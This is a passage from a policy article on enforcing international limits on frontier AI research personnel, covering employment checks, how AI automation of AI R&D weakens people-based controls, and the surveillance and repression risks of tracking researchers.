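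Employment checks would probably catch a researcher who moves abroad for a job sooner than one who advises by video and can call the work consulting. The checks would also work poorly once a researcher had moved to a country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors search suspicious sites in member countries at 24 hours' notice, but only if the agreement's executive council approved unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own laboratories.

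### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that a covert program needs people, but it needs fewer each year because AI systems now do part of the work. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that since September it has had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

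The independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Depending on the method, the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

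AI models are still better at doing tasks than at coming up with ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a new paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's agents complete 79 percent of tasks that involve checking training runs, but only 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

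The effect on a rule about people can be put roughly in numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

and labor includes the work of both people and AI systems. Suppose a control on people cuts a program's labor to a tenth and leaves its chips alone. Progress falls to 0.1^0.55, or about 28 percent of its old rate. If AI systems then do nine times as much work as the remaining people, labor and progress return to where they were, and the control has achieved nothing. Cutting the chips to a tenth would reduce progress to about 35 percent. The program could not easily make up that loss with AI labor, since AI labor runs on chips too.

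The model is crude because it treats an hour of an AI system's work as a perfect substitute for an hour of a person's. Epoch's test suggests that this isn't yet true of the most creative work. Tadepalli concludes that AI assistance accounts for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up once the growth in its research computing is counted, and he sees this as a reason to regulate research computing.

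Automation also makes a covert program easier to hide. A government that replaced 180 members of a 200-person team with AI systems would have 180 fewer people who might reveal the program. It could download an open model, whose weights take up about a terabyte, and run it on a few chips. Scher points out that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them closely is also easier to justify.

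For now the change probably makes a few people more valuable, because someone has to choose the problems, notice when an agent's result is wrong, and know how to organize hundreds of agents into a research team. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". An engineer who built those systems knows much of the same information, and an assistance rule could still keep that engineer out of a foreign lab.

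How long this will last is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast that extrapolates Anthropic's data to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. By comparison, it took the United States more than five years to arrest Daniel Duggan after a grand jury indicted him.

### Surveillance and repression

A government that tracks where scientists work and questions them about their research could easily use that system for other purposes. Scher lists political repression, the suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and leaks of sensitive information as risks. A government could call a dissident programmer an AI researcher and demand to see the programmer's messages. It could also ask other members of the agreement to help find critics who had fled abroad.

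Democracies can also do damage by casting suspicion on researchers. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage that led to charges against academics, many of Chinese descent. In January 2021 agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for allegedly failing to disclose ties to China. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, and the department ended the initiative in February 2022. If similar suspicion fell on AI researchers, some would take their know-how abroad, which an assistance rule is supposed to prevent.

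Scher and his colleagues propose several safeguards. A researcher's own government could oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Software that checks a lab's code could report only violations to the inspectors. Officials would have to keep what they learned confidential.

Some of these protections conflict. An official from a researcher's own government may stop foreign inspectors from bullying the researcher, but the researcher is unlikely to reveal that government's secret project in front of the official. Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing an intelligence-sharing rule that forbids passing information on, possibly even to oversight bodies, without the originating agency's permission. That protects secrets, but a wrongly accused researcher might never find out the reason for the accusation.

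The list of experts would itself be dangerous, because a recruiter for a covert program would want to steal the names, skills and current jobs of the few hundred people who can lead a frontier training run. Governments could reduce the risk by keeping separate national lists and sharing only answers to specific questions, such as whether a named person still works where they claim to.
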